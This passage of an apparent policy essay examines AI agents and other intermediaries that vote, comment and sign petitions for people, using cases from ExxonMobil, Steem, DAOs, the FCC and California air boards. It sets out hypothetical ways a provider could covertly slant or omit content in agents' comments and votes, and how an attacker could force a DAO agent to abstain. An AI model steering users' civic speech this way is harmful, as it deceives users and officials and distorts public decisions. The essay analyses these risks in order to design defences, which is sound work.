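By 1 March 2026, more than 100,000 shareholders together holding over 3% of the shares had enrolled in ExxonMobil's board-aligned automatic voting programme, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Pension Asks Exxon to Alter ‘Self-Interested’ Voting Program* (2026). New York City's pension funds asked the company to offer other standing instructions, such as always voting against management. In their proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation*, the funds noted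 that ExxonMobil had itself criticised automatic voting in 2019, when investors were following proxy advisers' policies.

The proposal to change ExxonMobil's standing-instruction voting programme won 23.5% of the vote at the 2026 annual meeting, according to the company's *Summary of 2026 Proxy Voting Results* (2026). Members' shares were voted against it unless they overrode their standing instructions. A default is hard to change when it also applies to votes on changing it, although this one covered far too few votes to decide the result.

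The board also won its most disputed item, moving the company's legal home to Texas, with 71.2%. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (Westcott, 2026) credits the programme and a higher turnout with helping the board. The programme's contribution was small. Holders of 87.8% of the shares took part, so the programme's 3% of all shares came to about 3.4% of the votes. Even if every member backed the move and would not otherwise have voted, support without them would have been about 70.2%.

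The programme could matter much more if all the silent individual investors enrolled, because the board would then start every vote with some 30% of the company's shares. ExxonMobil created the programme after a rival campaign put three dissident directors on its board, according to BFA (2026), a law firm suing on behalf of a Florida pension fund. In its complaint, the firm describes the programme as an attempt to obtain "automatic, perpetual proxy votes". The courts haven't settled the dispute. Law360's *NJ Judge Sends Exxon Retail Voting Program Suit To Texas* reports that a federal judge transferred a police pension fund's case to Texas in August 2026 because it had too little connection with New Jersey.

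The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026) proposes another default. Unless a shareholder opts out, a company could use the proxy it holds from her to vote on some shareholder proposals that never appeared in its materials. The company could therefore cast her vote on a question she had never seen.

### Switzerland's ban on company and bank proxies

Swiss law takes the opposite approach to ExxonMobil's. In March 2013, 68% of Swiss voters approved businessman Thomas Minder's initiative against excessive executive pay. It banned a listed company's officers, and the banks that held people's shares, from acting as shareholders' proxies. Until then, a bank that had no instructions followed the board's recommendations, which helped the people whose pay was in question.

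Shareholders now elect an independent proxy each year, who must vote as instructed and abstain where there are no instructions. In the worked example, the result stays at 24 to 16 and the board gains no votes from the silent 60. The proxy must also keep each shareholder's instructions confidential until the meeting. The proxy may give the company general information about the instructions, but only in the last three working days, and must tell the meeting what was disclosed. The board therefore has little time to learn that it is losing and put pressure on particular shareholders.

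Under the ban, a Swiss shareholder can still tell the independent proxy to vote as the board recommends, but the shareholder has to make that choice.

An equivalent rule for AI would forbid a provider to fill in the votes its users leave blank. The rule would stop the provider from making its own recommendation the default vote, but not from steering what an agent infers about its user's views. An agent that has talked with its user for a year can infer a view for her on almost any question, and the provider could treat that view as her instruction. Requiring abstention therefore protects users only if the law defines an instruction as something the user has said about the question, which would rule out much of what makes inferred voting attractive.

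### How much proxy advisers influence votes

Proxy advisers influence votes without casting most of them, so they are a good comparison for agents that only advise. Two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis, have about 90% of the market, according to *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (Adams, Landau and colleagues, 2026). A change in either firm's policy can therefore reach many investors at once.

*Staying Alive* (Carter, Carlock and colleagues, 2026), a study on Harvard Law School's governance forum, looked for evidence of ISS's influence by comparing average support for items that ISS backed with average support for items it opposed. It covered meetings of S&P 500 companies in the first half of 2026.

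| Type of vote | Gap in 2025 | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | 26 points | 28 points |
| Shareholder proposals on social issues | 18 points | 24 points |
| Shareholder proposals on governance | 35 points | 23 points |
| Uncontested directors | 13.3 points | 12.6 points |

Carter and her colleagues conclude that ISS's influence hasn't waned. Westcott, looking at all US companies, thinks it is declining in votes on pay. Pay plans that ISS opposed got 74% support on average, up from 72.6% a year earlier, while average support for all pay plans rose by less, from 90.6% to 91.4%. Both may be right, since the largest companies have different shareholders from the rest.

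Neither comparison isolates ISS's effect, because ISS tends to oppose pay plans that investors would dislike anyway. Carter and colleagues suggest that its recommendations now follow investors' priorities more closely, which would widen the gap even if nobody read them. A 2016 study by Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen provides stronger evidence. ISS used a numerical cutoff to choose which companies' pay to examine more closely, so companies just above and below it were similar except in their chance of getting a negative recommendation. Malenko and Shen found that such a recommendation cut support by about 25 percentage points in 2010–11. The figure is old, but it shows that advice alone can change about a quarter of the votes, even among professional investors who are free to ignore it.

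Governments have responded to that influence. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review the advisers, and several states passed laws that make it harder to recommend voting against management. Courts blocked the Indiana and Kansas laws on free-speech grounds. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season* (2026) notes that a federal appeals court had also limited the SEC's power to regulate voting advice. The law still distinguishes casting a vote from recommending one, and regulators have much more room to regulate the first.

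Designers of voting agents can learn from how one proxy adviser responded to a Texas law. A court order protected ISS and Glass Lewis from the law but didn't cover their competitors. According to Westcott, one of those competitors, the environmental and social campaign group As You Sow, temporarily changed its guidelines to support management on every item at Texas companies. It told its subscribers about the change, and they could presumably go elsewhere, but state pressure on one intermediary had still reversed the default vote of all its clients at those companies.

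### JPMorgan and Wells Fargo replace advisers with AI

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm, which oversees more than $7 trillion, replaced outside advisers with Proxy IQ for votes at American companies. Proxy IQ is an internal AI platform that gathers and analyses data from about 3,000 annual meetings. Carter and colleagues report that Wells Fargo has also adopted an AI voting tool, but they don't describe it.

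Little is publicly known about how closely people supervise these systems. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, writes that JPMorgan will rely "solely" on its platform, which sounds like automatic voting. Adams and colleagues describe only collecting and analysing data, which would leave the decisions to portfolio managers. Neither Torrenzano nor Adams and colleagues say whether somebody approves each vote. Even if somebody does, a manager voting at 3,000 meetings may approve most recommendations without much thought.

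JPMorgan sets the policy, and the savers whose money it invests don't write the platform's instructions. As Torrenzano observes, a bank that complained about gatekeepers may have become one. The change still has advantages. Twenty managers with separate policies are a less concentrated group than two advisers with 90% of the market, and JPMorgan owes its clients a legal duty that an adviser may not owe. But the managers would be less independent than they seem if they all built their tools on the same model. Hall's copy of ISS needed only a system prompt, which suggests that one firm's views could also easily reappear in another's software.

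### Giving the vote back to the saver

Pass-through voting lets fund investors influence how the manager votes their part of the fund. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have introduced versions of it since 2021. Investors usually pick a policy from a short list instead of voting on each item. The list may include a standard policy, an environmental one and one that follows a religious tradition.

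Few investors use the option to choose a voting policy. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) cites a Vanguard pilot in which 2% of eligible investors took part. Torrenzano says only 8% of BlackRock's funds offer the option. Each policy also covers many issues at once, so an investor who supports climate proposals everywhere except in her own industry won't find a policy on the list that matches her views.

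Fulay and colleagues propose an AI representative for each investor. It would learn from survey answers, open questions or a long interview, then estimate how likely she is to support each proposal. The fund would add up the estimates in proportion to money invested:

estimated support = Σ vᵢ × pᵢ

where vᵢ is investor *i*'s share of the fund and pᵢ is the estimated probability that she would vote yes. Investors would get a message explaining each vote and could correct the representative's mistakes. The paper is a proposal and reports no trial of its own. It recommends testing the estimates against investors' real votes first, since earlier work found that models predict some groups' opinions less well than others'.

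How a fund converts estimates of its investors' views into votes affects how easily an AI provider can steer those votes. Fulay and colleagues would allow a fund either to keep each investor's estimated probability of supporting a proposal or to round it to a yes or no. If 100 equal investors each have a 52% chance of supporting a proposal, keeping the probabilities gives 52% support and rounding gives 100%. If a provider then lowers every estimate by four points, support falls to 48% with the first method and to zero with the second. A fund that casts all its votes with the majority of its investors has the same weakness, even if it doesn't round the individual estimates. Keeping the probabilities and splitting the fund's votes accordingly would greatly reduce the effect of a small bias.

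Fulay and colleagues also suggest that a representative might eventually vote as the investor would if she had more time and knowledge. This could help because most investors know very little about the items on the ballot, but it would remove the best available check on the provider, which is to compare the representative's votes with what the investor says she wants. When the two differ, the provider can always reply that she would agree if she had read more. Fulay and colleagues call AI representatives "incorruptible", and they may be, in the sense that nobody can bribe software, but the company running the software can still be corrupted. The paper acknowledges the risk of manipulation and calls for auditable systems without centralised control.

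The strongest argument for having a representative vote people's shares is that most individual shareholders don't vote at all, so one that is right 80% of the time would give them more say than they have now. That is reasonable for someone who wouldn't otherwise vote, provided the representative's errors are random.

### The exchanges that voted their customers' tokens

A custodian can capture a vote just by holding other people's shares or tokens if no rule forbids it to vote them. The clearest case is Steem, a blockchain whose token holders elected twenty "witnesses" to run the network and approve changes to it. Each account could give its full voting weight to each of up to thirty candidates, so whoever controlled a majority of the votes could fill all twenty places.

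In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the rival Tron network, bought Steemit, the company behind Steem's main website. The purchase came with a large stock of tokens, which the company had promised not to use in elections. The witnesses didn't trust Sun to keep that promise and froze the tokens.

On 2 March three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, voted with tokens that customers had deposited with them for trading. Their votes and others on Sun's side replaced all twenty witnesses, and the new witnesses unfroze Sun's tokens. The customers hadn't asked for this, and most of them probably didn't know they had votes. The exchanges also had to lock the tokens before voting with them, and unlocking took thirteen weeks, so they had tied up money that customers might want back.

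Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, said he had approved what he thought was a routine upgrade. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes within days, and the old witnesses regained some of their places. Neither side then had the seventeen witnesses needed to change the network's rules. On 20 March Sun's opponents launched a copy of the blockchain called Hive, which gave Steem's holders matching balances but left out the tokens Sun had acquired with Steemit. In May Steem's witnesses seized tokens worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, many belonging to people who had backed Hive.

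People noticed within hours because Steem's records were public. They could see large exchange accounts voting, which led them to ask whose tokens these were. If a provider's agents voted from 1.2 million separate accounts, there would be no such clue. Zhao's explanation is also worrying because, if it is true, one executive's inattention was enough to commit a great many customers' votes.

A broker who did this in a U.S. director election would break the rules described above. Steem had no similar rules, and its voting system couldn't distinguish owners from custodians.

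### AI delegates in DAOs

Some DAOs now let members delegate their votes to software. DeGov's *Agent Voting* (2025) describes an AI delegate that votes for anyone who assigns tokens to it. When someone makes a proposal, the agent posts a summary on X with a poll. After the poll closes, the agent combines three inputs: the poll result counts for 40%, the mood and quality of the comments for 30%, and the votes already cast in the DAO for 30%. It then votes for the option with the most support, rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and publishes its reasons.

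The agent doesn't ask what the members who delegated to it want. It follows the crowd, much as mirrored voting does, but the crowd on X needn't own any tokens. Suppose 40% of the votes already cast in the DAO favour a proposal, compared with 80% of the poll and 60% of the comments. If the agent simply averages these by weight, it arrives at

0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 62%

and votes yes with its delegators' tokens, although most of the tokens so far have gone the other way.

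To address part of this problem, DeGov's agent looks for signs of fake accounts in the poll, and abstains when opinion on X conflicts sharply with the votes in the DAO. But an attacker can also win by making the agent abstain. Someone who expects it to vote no could flood the poll with yes votes until the signals conflict, which would remove all the tokens the agent controls from the count. The agent also gives extra weight to "influential voices" in the comments, which favours people with large followings, and the company that runs X has some control over who sees the poll.

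Publishing the reasons lets a member see why the agent voted as it did and take her tokens back if she disagrees. But she can't easily tell whether those reasons produced the vote, and whoever configures the strategy could change the weights for every delegator at once. Buterin has proposed personal agents that would vote from each member's own views and keep those views private. They would avoid the influence of other voters but give outsiders less to inspect.

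### What carries over to one person, one vote

The rule that transfers best is that an intermediary may not vote without instructions. People already have the right not to vote in public elections, and an agent that abstains when it has no instructions preserves that right. Time limits also transfer well. American proxy rules limit a proxy to a single meeting, and an agent's authority could likewise expire after each election, so that the user has to renew it. ExxonMobil's programme is a warning that a reminder and a way to opt out can quickly replace that limit.

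Switzerland's separation of custody from voting should also carry over, at least in part. Lawmakers could forbid providers to set the default, and require any service that offers standing instructions to include some written by other organisations, as New York's pension funds asked ExxonMobil to do. A user could then tell her agent to follow a trade union, a taxpayers' group or a neighbour on questions she hadn't considered. The provider would still run the software that carries out these instructions, so the rule wouldn't stop it from steering votes secretly.

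Mirrored voting should stay out of public elections. In the worked example it turns 40 votes into 100, so each active voter in effect gets two and a half votes. There is an argument for mirroring with shares, because shareholders mostly want the price to rise and those who vote may be a fair guide to the rest. Citizens don't share a single aim, and those who don't vote often differ in age, income and opinions from those who do. The need to reach a quorum doesn't justify mirroring either. Italy requires a majority of the electorate to turn out before a referendum can repeal a law, and opponents of repeal regularly urge people to stay at home. A default that counted silent citizens as present would stop them from opposing repeal in this way.

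A fund manager's duty to clients is only a partial model for AI providers. A court can ask whether a vote was likely to make investors money, but it has no similar measure for a citizen's vote on abortion or a war. A provider's duty would have to rest on what the user wanted, which is much harder to establish when she has never said. Company law can also tolerate a large bloc of votes because the shareholder who holds it loses money if the company does badly. A provider casting 1.2 million users' votes bears no such loss, and may gain from a decision that harms them.

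Funds in the United States must publish how they vote, which has made much of the research on advisers possible. A personal agent's votes should stay secret, so its provider could publish only the totals for each question, and users could not check whether those totals included their votes.

The biggest difference may be that investors can leave. A shareholder who dislikes the result can sell, and Steem's users could copy their network and continue without Sun, but residents can't copy their city. Rules that are good enough for shares and tokens, where a bad vote costs money and people can leave, may therefore be too weak for a vote on how everyone in a place has to live.

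## Petitions and comments sent in other people's names

Residents who can't leave a city can still try to change its rules between elections by signing petitions and sending comments to officials. A comment is much easier to fake than a vote, because polling stations check each voter against a register, while many American agencies accept a comment from anyone who types a name into a form. Companies have already exploited this on a huge scale, using technology simpler than personal agents.

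### How agencies use comments

Federal agencies write the detailed rules that put American laws into practice, such as limits on how much of a pollutant a factory may release. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, let "interested persons" comment in writing, consider the comments, and explain its final decision. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. In practice anyone may comment, including companies, foreigners and people who don't give their names.

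Courts require an agency to respond only to significant comments, roughly those that would be a reason to change the rule if they were right. Suppose an agency proposes to let farms spray waste water on their fields, and one farmer shows that its safety calculations ignore shallow wells. The agency has to respond to that point, or a court may strike down the rule as arbitrary. But if 100,000 people write only that they hate the rule, the agency can answer them all in one sentence. In *U.S. Cellular v. FCC* (2001), a federal appeals court held that an agency doesn't have to take the approach that most commenters favour.

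Agencies have good reasons not to count comments as votes. People choose whether to comment, so commenters may not resemble the public, and Congress told agencies to decide on the law and the evidence. But large numbers of comments can still influence officials, who can see them as a sign that a decision will cause political trouble or use them to justify a decision already made. State and local bodies follow their own procedural laws, and their members are often mayors or councillors who will soon face voters, so a large number of comments may worry them more.

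### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking websites, slowing them down or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. In May 2021 the New York attorney general's office reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*.

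People on both sides of the debate over repealing net neutrality rules sent fake comments. Broadband for America, whose members included AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, or about 49 cents per comment. A 19-year-old college student used automated software to send 7.7 million comments against repeal under fake names. Investigators couldn't identify the source of another 1.6 million fake comments against repeal.

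The broadband group had hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. These companies were supposed to recruit supporters by offering gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of them instead copied names and addresses they already had and reported that these people had agreed to take part. One used information from a data breach. In internal documents, the industry described the aim as giving the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal.

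The attorney general's office criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role, but found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud directly. It concluded that they hadn't broken New York law. The lead generators paid instead, as figures from Insurance Journal (2023) show:

| Company | Fake comments or responses | Penalties and repaid profits |
|---|---|---|
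| Fluent | about 4.8 million | } |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | } over $4.4 million together |
| Opt-Intelligence | over 250,000 | } |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient, which passed on other firms' responses | over 840,000 | $85,000 |

Lead ID's payment comes to two cents for each response it invented. The settlements with the first three companies also required them to change how they run campaigns, which may matter more than the money. But if a client is liable only when it knows about the fraud, it has an incentive not to ask how its supplier got so many supporters so quickly.

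The same investigation also found more than a million fake comments in rulemakings other than net neutrality, and more than 3.5 million fake digital signatures on letters and petitions to officials.

None of this shows that fake comments caused the repeal. The fakes against it slightly outnumbered the fakes for it, and the FCC repealed the rules anyway. Hundreds of thousands of the comments calling for repeal were strikingly similar, which helped investigators. They may not have that advantage again, because a language model could now give each comment its own wording, family details and spelling mistakes for very little money.

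### The vote on gas heaters in Los Angeles

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have set rising sales targets for electric heat pumps and charged fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths by making the air cleaner. Most items on the board's agenda attract a handful of comments, but the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules. It rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5.

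A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that called itself an AI-powered platform for grassroots advocacy. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer questions about who paid for the campaign.

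One of the emails thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address, although that alone proves little, since an advocacy platform may send emails for people who have agreed to it. The district's staff contacted 172 people to ask whether they had sent their comments. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that only five replied, of whom two said yes and three knew nothing about the letters.

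Three of the five people who answered said they hadn't sent the comments, but another 167 never answered. The unauthorised share of the 172 emails could therefore be anywhere from under 2%, if all 167 had sent their comments, to almost 99%, if none had. The district rightly said that it couldn't draw a definite conclusion.

CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denies the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirms it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. He has also described contacting more than half a million people from a database of advocates, which implies that the senders took part willingly. The response rate would then be about 4%, which is believable for people who had backed such campaigns before. Klink says the company made it easy for residents to voice their own concerns. But he also says it guaranteed its results in advance, which is less reassuring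 given how the lead generators of 2017 met their targets.

The headline's claim that the comments "swayed" the decision goes further than the evidence. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink boasted that they made "a massive difference", but he did so in a sponsored article about a campaign he had run. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air*, written by someone who watched the meeting, reports that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One member, Carlos Rodriguez, said that some constituents were ready to run him out of town.

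The board faced a lot of other pressure. By Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and about 250 people joined the meeting, many worried about cost. Two members would have had to change sides for the rules to pass. The emails may have swayed two members, but nobody has shown that they did.

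### The Bay Area letters

A similar dispute arose around San Francisco, where the Bay Area Air District was considering the future of a rule to phase out gas water heaters. The Common Sense Coalition, organised by a business group, the Bay Area Council, used the Speak4 platform to email the district's board members. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of the emails were sent in people's names without their consent, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. One of the ten, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, called his letter "forged".

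By October 2026 the number in question had grown. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company paid by the council had sent at least 85 letters that residents hadn't written and sent themselves. These aren't necessarily all forgeries, because a resident might agree to let a platform write and send a letter. Chevron, a member of the council, gave it about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The council didn't explain what the money was for, and at least some of the disputed emails date from 2025, before the payment.

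The letters brought up the cost to homeowners and asked for more economic analysis first, rather than simply demanding that the district drop the rule. That spring the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. This doesn't prove that the letters caused the recommendation, but a modest request for more study is probably easier for an agency to grant than a demand for repeal, and it is also easier to slip into someone else's letter without that person objecting.

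The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that supported the clean-air rules, asked California's attorney general and local prosecutors to investigate. Twenty-two state and local officials later backed inquiries into both campaigns. In mid-March Takemura reported that nobody had opened a formal investigation into the Los Angeles case. Neither case appears to have led to charges or findings.

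### California's new law

California's legislature acted faster than its prosecutors, passing SB 1159 by 37–0 in the Senate and 74–0 in the Assembly, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on 30 September 2026. The bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), declares that AI systems and autonomous agents are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on rulemaking, public records and open meetings. It lets people use AI to take part themselves, if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". It also forbids knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person contacted a government agency.

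The ban covers a forger who uses a language model but perhaps not one who copies names from a marketing list into a template. If Clevinger's denial is true, the new ban wouldn't have applied to CiviClick's campaign even if every email had been forged. Lawmakers should have banned impersonation by any method. The section creating the ban also sets no penalty of its own.

Agencies may use a "disclosure verification tool" to detect AI. The law takes its criteria for such a tool from California's AI Transparency Act, which covers images, video and audio, so the tool is unlikely to help much with an email. Weinberg (2026), in *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking*, supported the bill before it passed but acknowledged that nobody had found a way to check at scale which comments come from humans.

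Detecting AI text would also catch people who mean what they submit, such as someone with poor English who writes a comment with an agent's help. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, opposed an earlier draft of the law because officials could dismiss speech they disliked by saying, "you're not human, you're an AI" (quoted in Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *SB 1159*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Christopher Cabaldon, was also the bill's author. The final law partly answers this objection by protecting people who use AI for themselves, including disabled people who use assistive technology.

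That protection also shows how badly the law fits steering by a provider. Suppose 50,000 users each ask their agent to send one comment. One comment per person is ordinary participation, and every user did contact the agency. The provider could slant all 50,000 comments without exceeding the limit on volume, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that it had falsely represented anyone as taking part.

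### Signing a petition

To put a new law on the ballot by petition in California, supporters need signatures from registered voters equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. A constitutional amendment requires 8%. County officials usually check a random sample of the signatures against their registration records. They check every signature only if the sample doesn't clearly indicate whether there are enough valid ones.

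Checks on petition signatures work well against invented people and clumsy forgeries, but they don't show whether the signer understood the petition. Some states make signatures public, which lets signers correct mistakes but exposes them to pressure.

The Supreme Court considered that trade-off in *Doe v. Reed* (2010). Opponents of a Washington state law giving same-sex couples more rights had gathered over 137,000 signatures to force a referendum on it. Other groups asked for the names, some intending to post them online, and the signers argued that they would face harassment. The Court ruled 8–1 that publishing the names of people who sign referendum petitions doesn't generally violate the First Amendment. Signers of a particular petition can still win an exemption by showing a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals.

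One of the Court's reasons was that publication could alert signers to fraud that officials would miss. Washington's officials ordinarily checked only 3% to 5% of signatures, and even a full check wouldn't reveal that a canvasser had misdescribed the petition to someone who signed it. The Court thought the signer was in the best position to detect this kind of fraud. A user could likewise search a public list to find out whether her agent had signed for her, without asking the provider. But her employer could search the list too, and the secret ballot removed that danger from elections. A private lookup service, in which voters could see only their own signatures, would keep most of the benefit.

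### Could an agent lawfully sign?

American courts have disagreed about whether a petition signature has to be made by hand on paper. In *Anderson v. Bell* (2010), Farley Anderson needed 1,000 signatures to run for governor of Utah as an independent, and the state's election officer refused to count the ones he had collected through a website. The Utah Supreme Court ruled for Anderson because state law defined a signature to include any name or mark that a person makes intending to authenticate a document, and an electronic one could meet that definition. The legislature barred electronic signatures on such petitions the following year.

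A California appeals court reached the opposite result in *Ni v. Slocum* (2011). Michael Ni had signed an initiative petition by drawing his signature on a smartphone screen. The state's election code requires each voter to "personally affix" a signature, printed name and address to the petition. The court read this as requiring ink on paper and left it to the legislature to decide whether electronic signing was safe enough.

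Neither case involved software that signed for someone, but California law fairly clearly doesn't allow it. If a signature drawn on a screen with the voter's own finger doesn't count, neither does one a program makes without her. Signing another person's name on an initiative petition is also a crime. Even a disabled voter who needs someone else to fill in her name and address must make her own mark in front of a witness. An agent could read the petition to her or fill in the address, but she would have to sign.

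While it stood, the Utah ruling left slightly more room for a user to argue that her agent's signature was her own. She might have cited the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most states have adopted and which recognises "electronic agents" that can make contracts without a human reviewing each one. But a contract mainly requires someone to be bound by it, whereas a petition is supposed to show that a certain number of voters support a proposal. A signature inferred from a user's old conversations shows only that the software predicted she would support the proposal.

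Unofficial and advisory petitions are much easier for agents to sign. To sign a petition on the UK Parliament's website, a person enters a name, email address and postcode, then clicks a link sent by email. An agent with access to its user's inbox could complete every step, including clicking the link, which is meant to confirm that the user signed. Parliament considers petitions for debate once they reach 100,000 signatures.

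A provider can steer a petition without having its agents sign anything. A provider might have 1.2 million users in a state, 6% of whom would sign a petition for a data-centre tax if their agents mentioned it. If the provider left the petition out of the weekly list of local news, the petition would lose 72,000 signatures, and an official who checked every submitted signature would find nothing wrong.

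### Catching impersonation

According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the New York attorney general's report recommended that agencies block unauthorised bulk submissions, that advocacy groups confirm people's consent, and that both these groups and their vendors be held responsible for comments sent on someone else's behalf. These are sensible precautions against forgery, but several defences based on them stop working once a user has agreed to let an agent write for her.

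| Defence | Forged name | Consenting user, steered agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the named person | Works if she replies | She confirms that she asked for a comment |
| Identity check | Usually works | She passes |
| Naming the tool and its client | Works only if the sender is honest or easy to trace | May reveal a pattern across users |
| Questioning a sample | Works if enough people reply | Works only if officials ask about the content |
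| Weighing reasons instead of numbers | Makes forgery much less useful | Leaves slanted or missing reasons |

The most direct way to check whether someone sent a comment is to ask them. Two county commissioners in North Carolina did this by accident in 2025 when they replied to emails backing a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. Takemura reports that CiviClick had also worked on that campaign. The South Coast district got few replies when it asked people months later. An agency should therefore ask when a comment arrives, and treat it as anonymous until the named person confirms it. The agency would still consider the arguments in the comment, but wouldn't attribute them to a resident who may never have heard of the rule.

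The confirmation has to reach the user without passing through her agent, for example by text message or post. That excludes some people and costs money. A small air district could probably afford 20,000 text messages more easily than 20,000 letters.

Contacting a sample takes less work than contacting everyone, and it can be enough if officials draw the names at random and follow up with people who don't reply. Planning Magazine reports that South Coast staff had already judged the emails suspect from their language and metadata before they contacted the small group. If they chose that group because its emails looked especially suspicious, the replies would be even weaker evidence about the other 20,000.

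An identity check is harder to evade than an email link. The South Coast district has considered a secure comment portal and a system requiring human verification. A login tied to an official identity document would have stopped the student with 7.7 million fake names and made the lead generators' work much harder. But it would deter people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a refinery worker reporting a leak or an immigrant afraid of the authorities, and it would give the agency a list of named people and their political opinions. It would be safer for an agency to require identification only when it intends to use the number of commenters as evidence of public opinion, and to accept anonymous facts and arguments from anyone.

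Disclosure would tell officials who organised a campaign. Each comment sent through a platform could list the tool, the client who paid and, if an AI model wrote the text, the model's developer. California's bot law wouldn't require this, because it covers bots that deceive people to make a sale or influence a vote in an election, and a comment to an air board does neither. In the Los Angeles case, the district could see CiviClick's address but not who had paid Klink. A forger could lie on the form, but an established company that lied repeatedly would leave a record for investigators.

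### When the user is real and the comment is slanted

Suppose a state regulator proposes that data centres should pay for the new power lines they need. An AI provider's users ask their agents to send comments, and 30,000 of these users support the rule. The provider adds a line to the system prompt so that every supportive comment also asks for another year of economic study. Most users skim the draft, see that it supports the rule and approve it. The regulator confirms that all 30,000 are real residents and texts each of them to ask whether they sent a comment. They truthfully say yes. The regulator then postpones the rule for a year because the rule's supporters appear to have asked for the delay.

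A better confirmation would ask about the content. Before the agent writes anything, the agency could ask the user on its form to say in one sentence what she wants, and store her answer with the finished comment. If 2% of users' own sentences mentioned the need for more study but 90% of the finished comments did, the regulator would have good reason to question the provider. The user would have to write the sentence herself, because an agent that wrote both would make them match.

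Disclosing the model would also let the regulator compare providers. If one company's agents asked for delay far more often than its rivals' agents, the regulator could investigate. The difference might come from the companies' customers rather than from bias in the model. The comparison also wouldn't reveal a bias shared by all the models.

Agencies can make forgery and steering less rewarding by giving little weight to the number of comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, takes roughly this approach in Recommendation 2021-1. The Conference distinguishes mass comments from computer-generated ones and from those falsely attributed to people. It suggests using software to group identical or nearly identical comments, and giving people a way to deal with comments that misuse their names. In 2023 President Biden ordered the White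 House's regulatory office to consider further guidance on all three kinds, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

An agency can treat 30,000 requests for more study as one argument and consider whether the existing study is adequate. A provider then gains little by having its agents repeat the request. If the agency needs to know how many people support a rule, it would learn far more from a survey of randomly chosen residents than from counting comments.

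Even an agency that weighs the reasons in comments can miss reasons that were left out. If a provider's agents omitted shallow wells from every farmer's comment, the agency might never learn about the wells, however carefully it read. Each farmer would still have sent a genuine comment with nothing false in it. Agencies can partly compensate by holding hearings and seeking out people whom a rule would affect, instead of relying on the comments they receive.

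Agencies also need to be careful about how they read comments. Weinberg describes a California programme that used AI to summarise more than a thousand detailed responses from residents after the Los Angeles wildfires of 2025, while preserving their own language. In a second exercise, with public employees, officials could trace recommendations back to particular comments. Those links are worth insisting on, because a company could have two chances to drop the same objection if residents used its AI to write their comments and the agency used it to summarise them. An official who read only the summary would have no reason to look for the missing objection.

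## Checking an agent's vote without creating a receipt

A user can read a comment before her agent sends it, but she can't watch the agent cast a secret vote. She would like proof that it voted for the data-centre tax, as she told it to. But if she can show that proof to other people, an employer or a vote buyer can demand it, which is what the secret ballot was meant to prevent. A voting agent therefore has to convince its user that it followed her instructions without giving her anything that would convince someone else.

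### How an activity log becomes a receipt

An employer could ask to see an agent's log, which might contain the user's instruction, the agent's choice, the time and a confirmation number. The employer might also get the log without the user handing it over. *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026), an article from the American law firm Loeb & Loeb, warns that the law treats chat transcripts as a third party's business records, which courts and governments can seize and companies can sell.

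A log on the user's own laptop is weak evidence of how she voted, because she could change a yes to a no before showing it to anyone. But in an encrypted election, a log can contain evidence that she can't fake. The voting software encrypts each vote with a random number, so that two yes votes look different, and posts the encrypted ballot publicly. Anyone who later learns the number can encrypt a yes with it and check whether it matches the posted ballot. An agent that logged everything would save that number.

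PSE builds privacy tools for the Ethereum blockchain, and its review *State of Private Voting 2026* (2026) describes a similar weakness in one of them, Semaphore. Semaphore hides who cast each vote, but a voter can prove which vote was hers by revealing the private values her software used.

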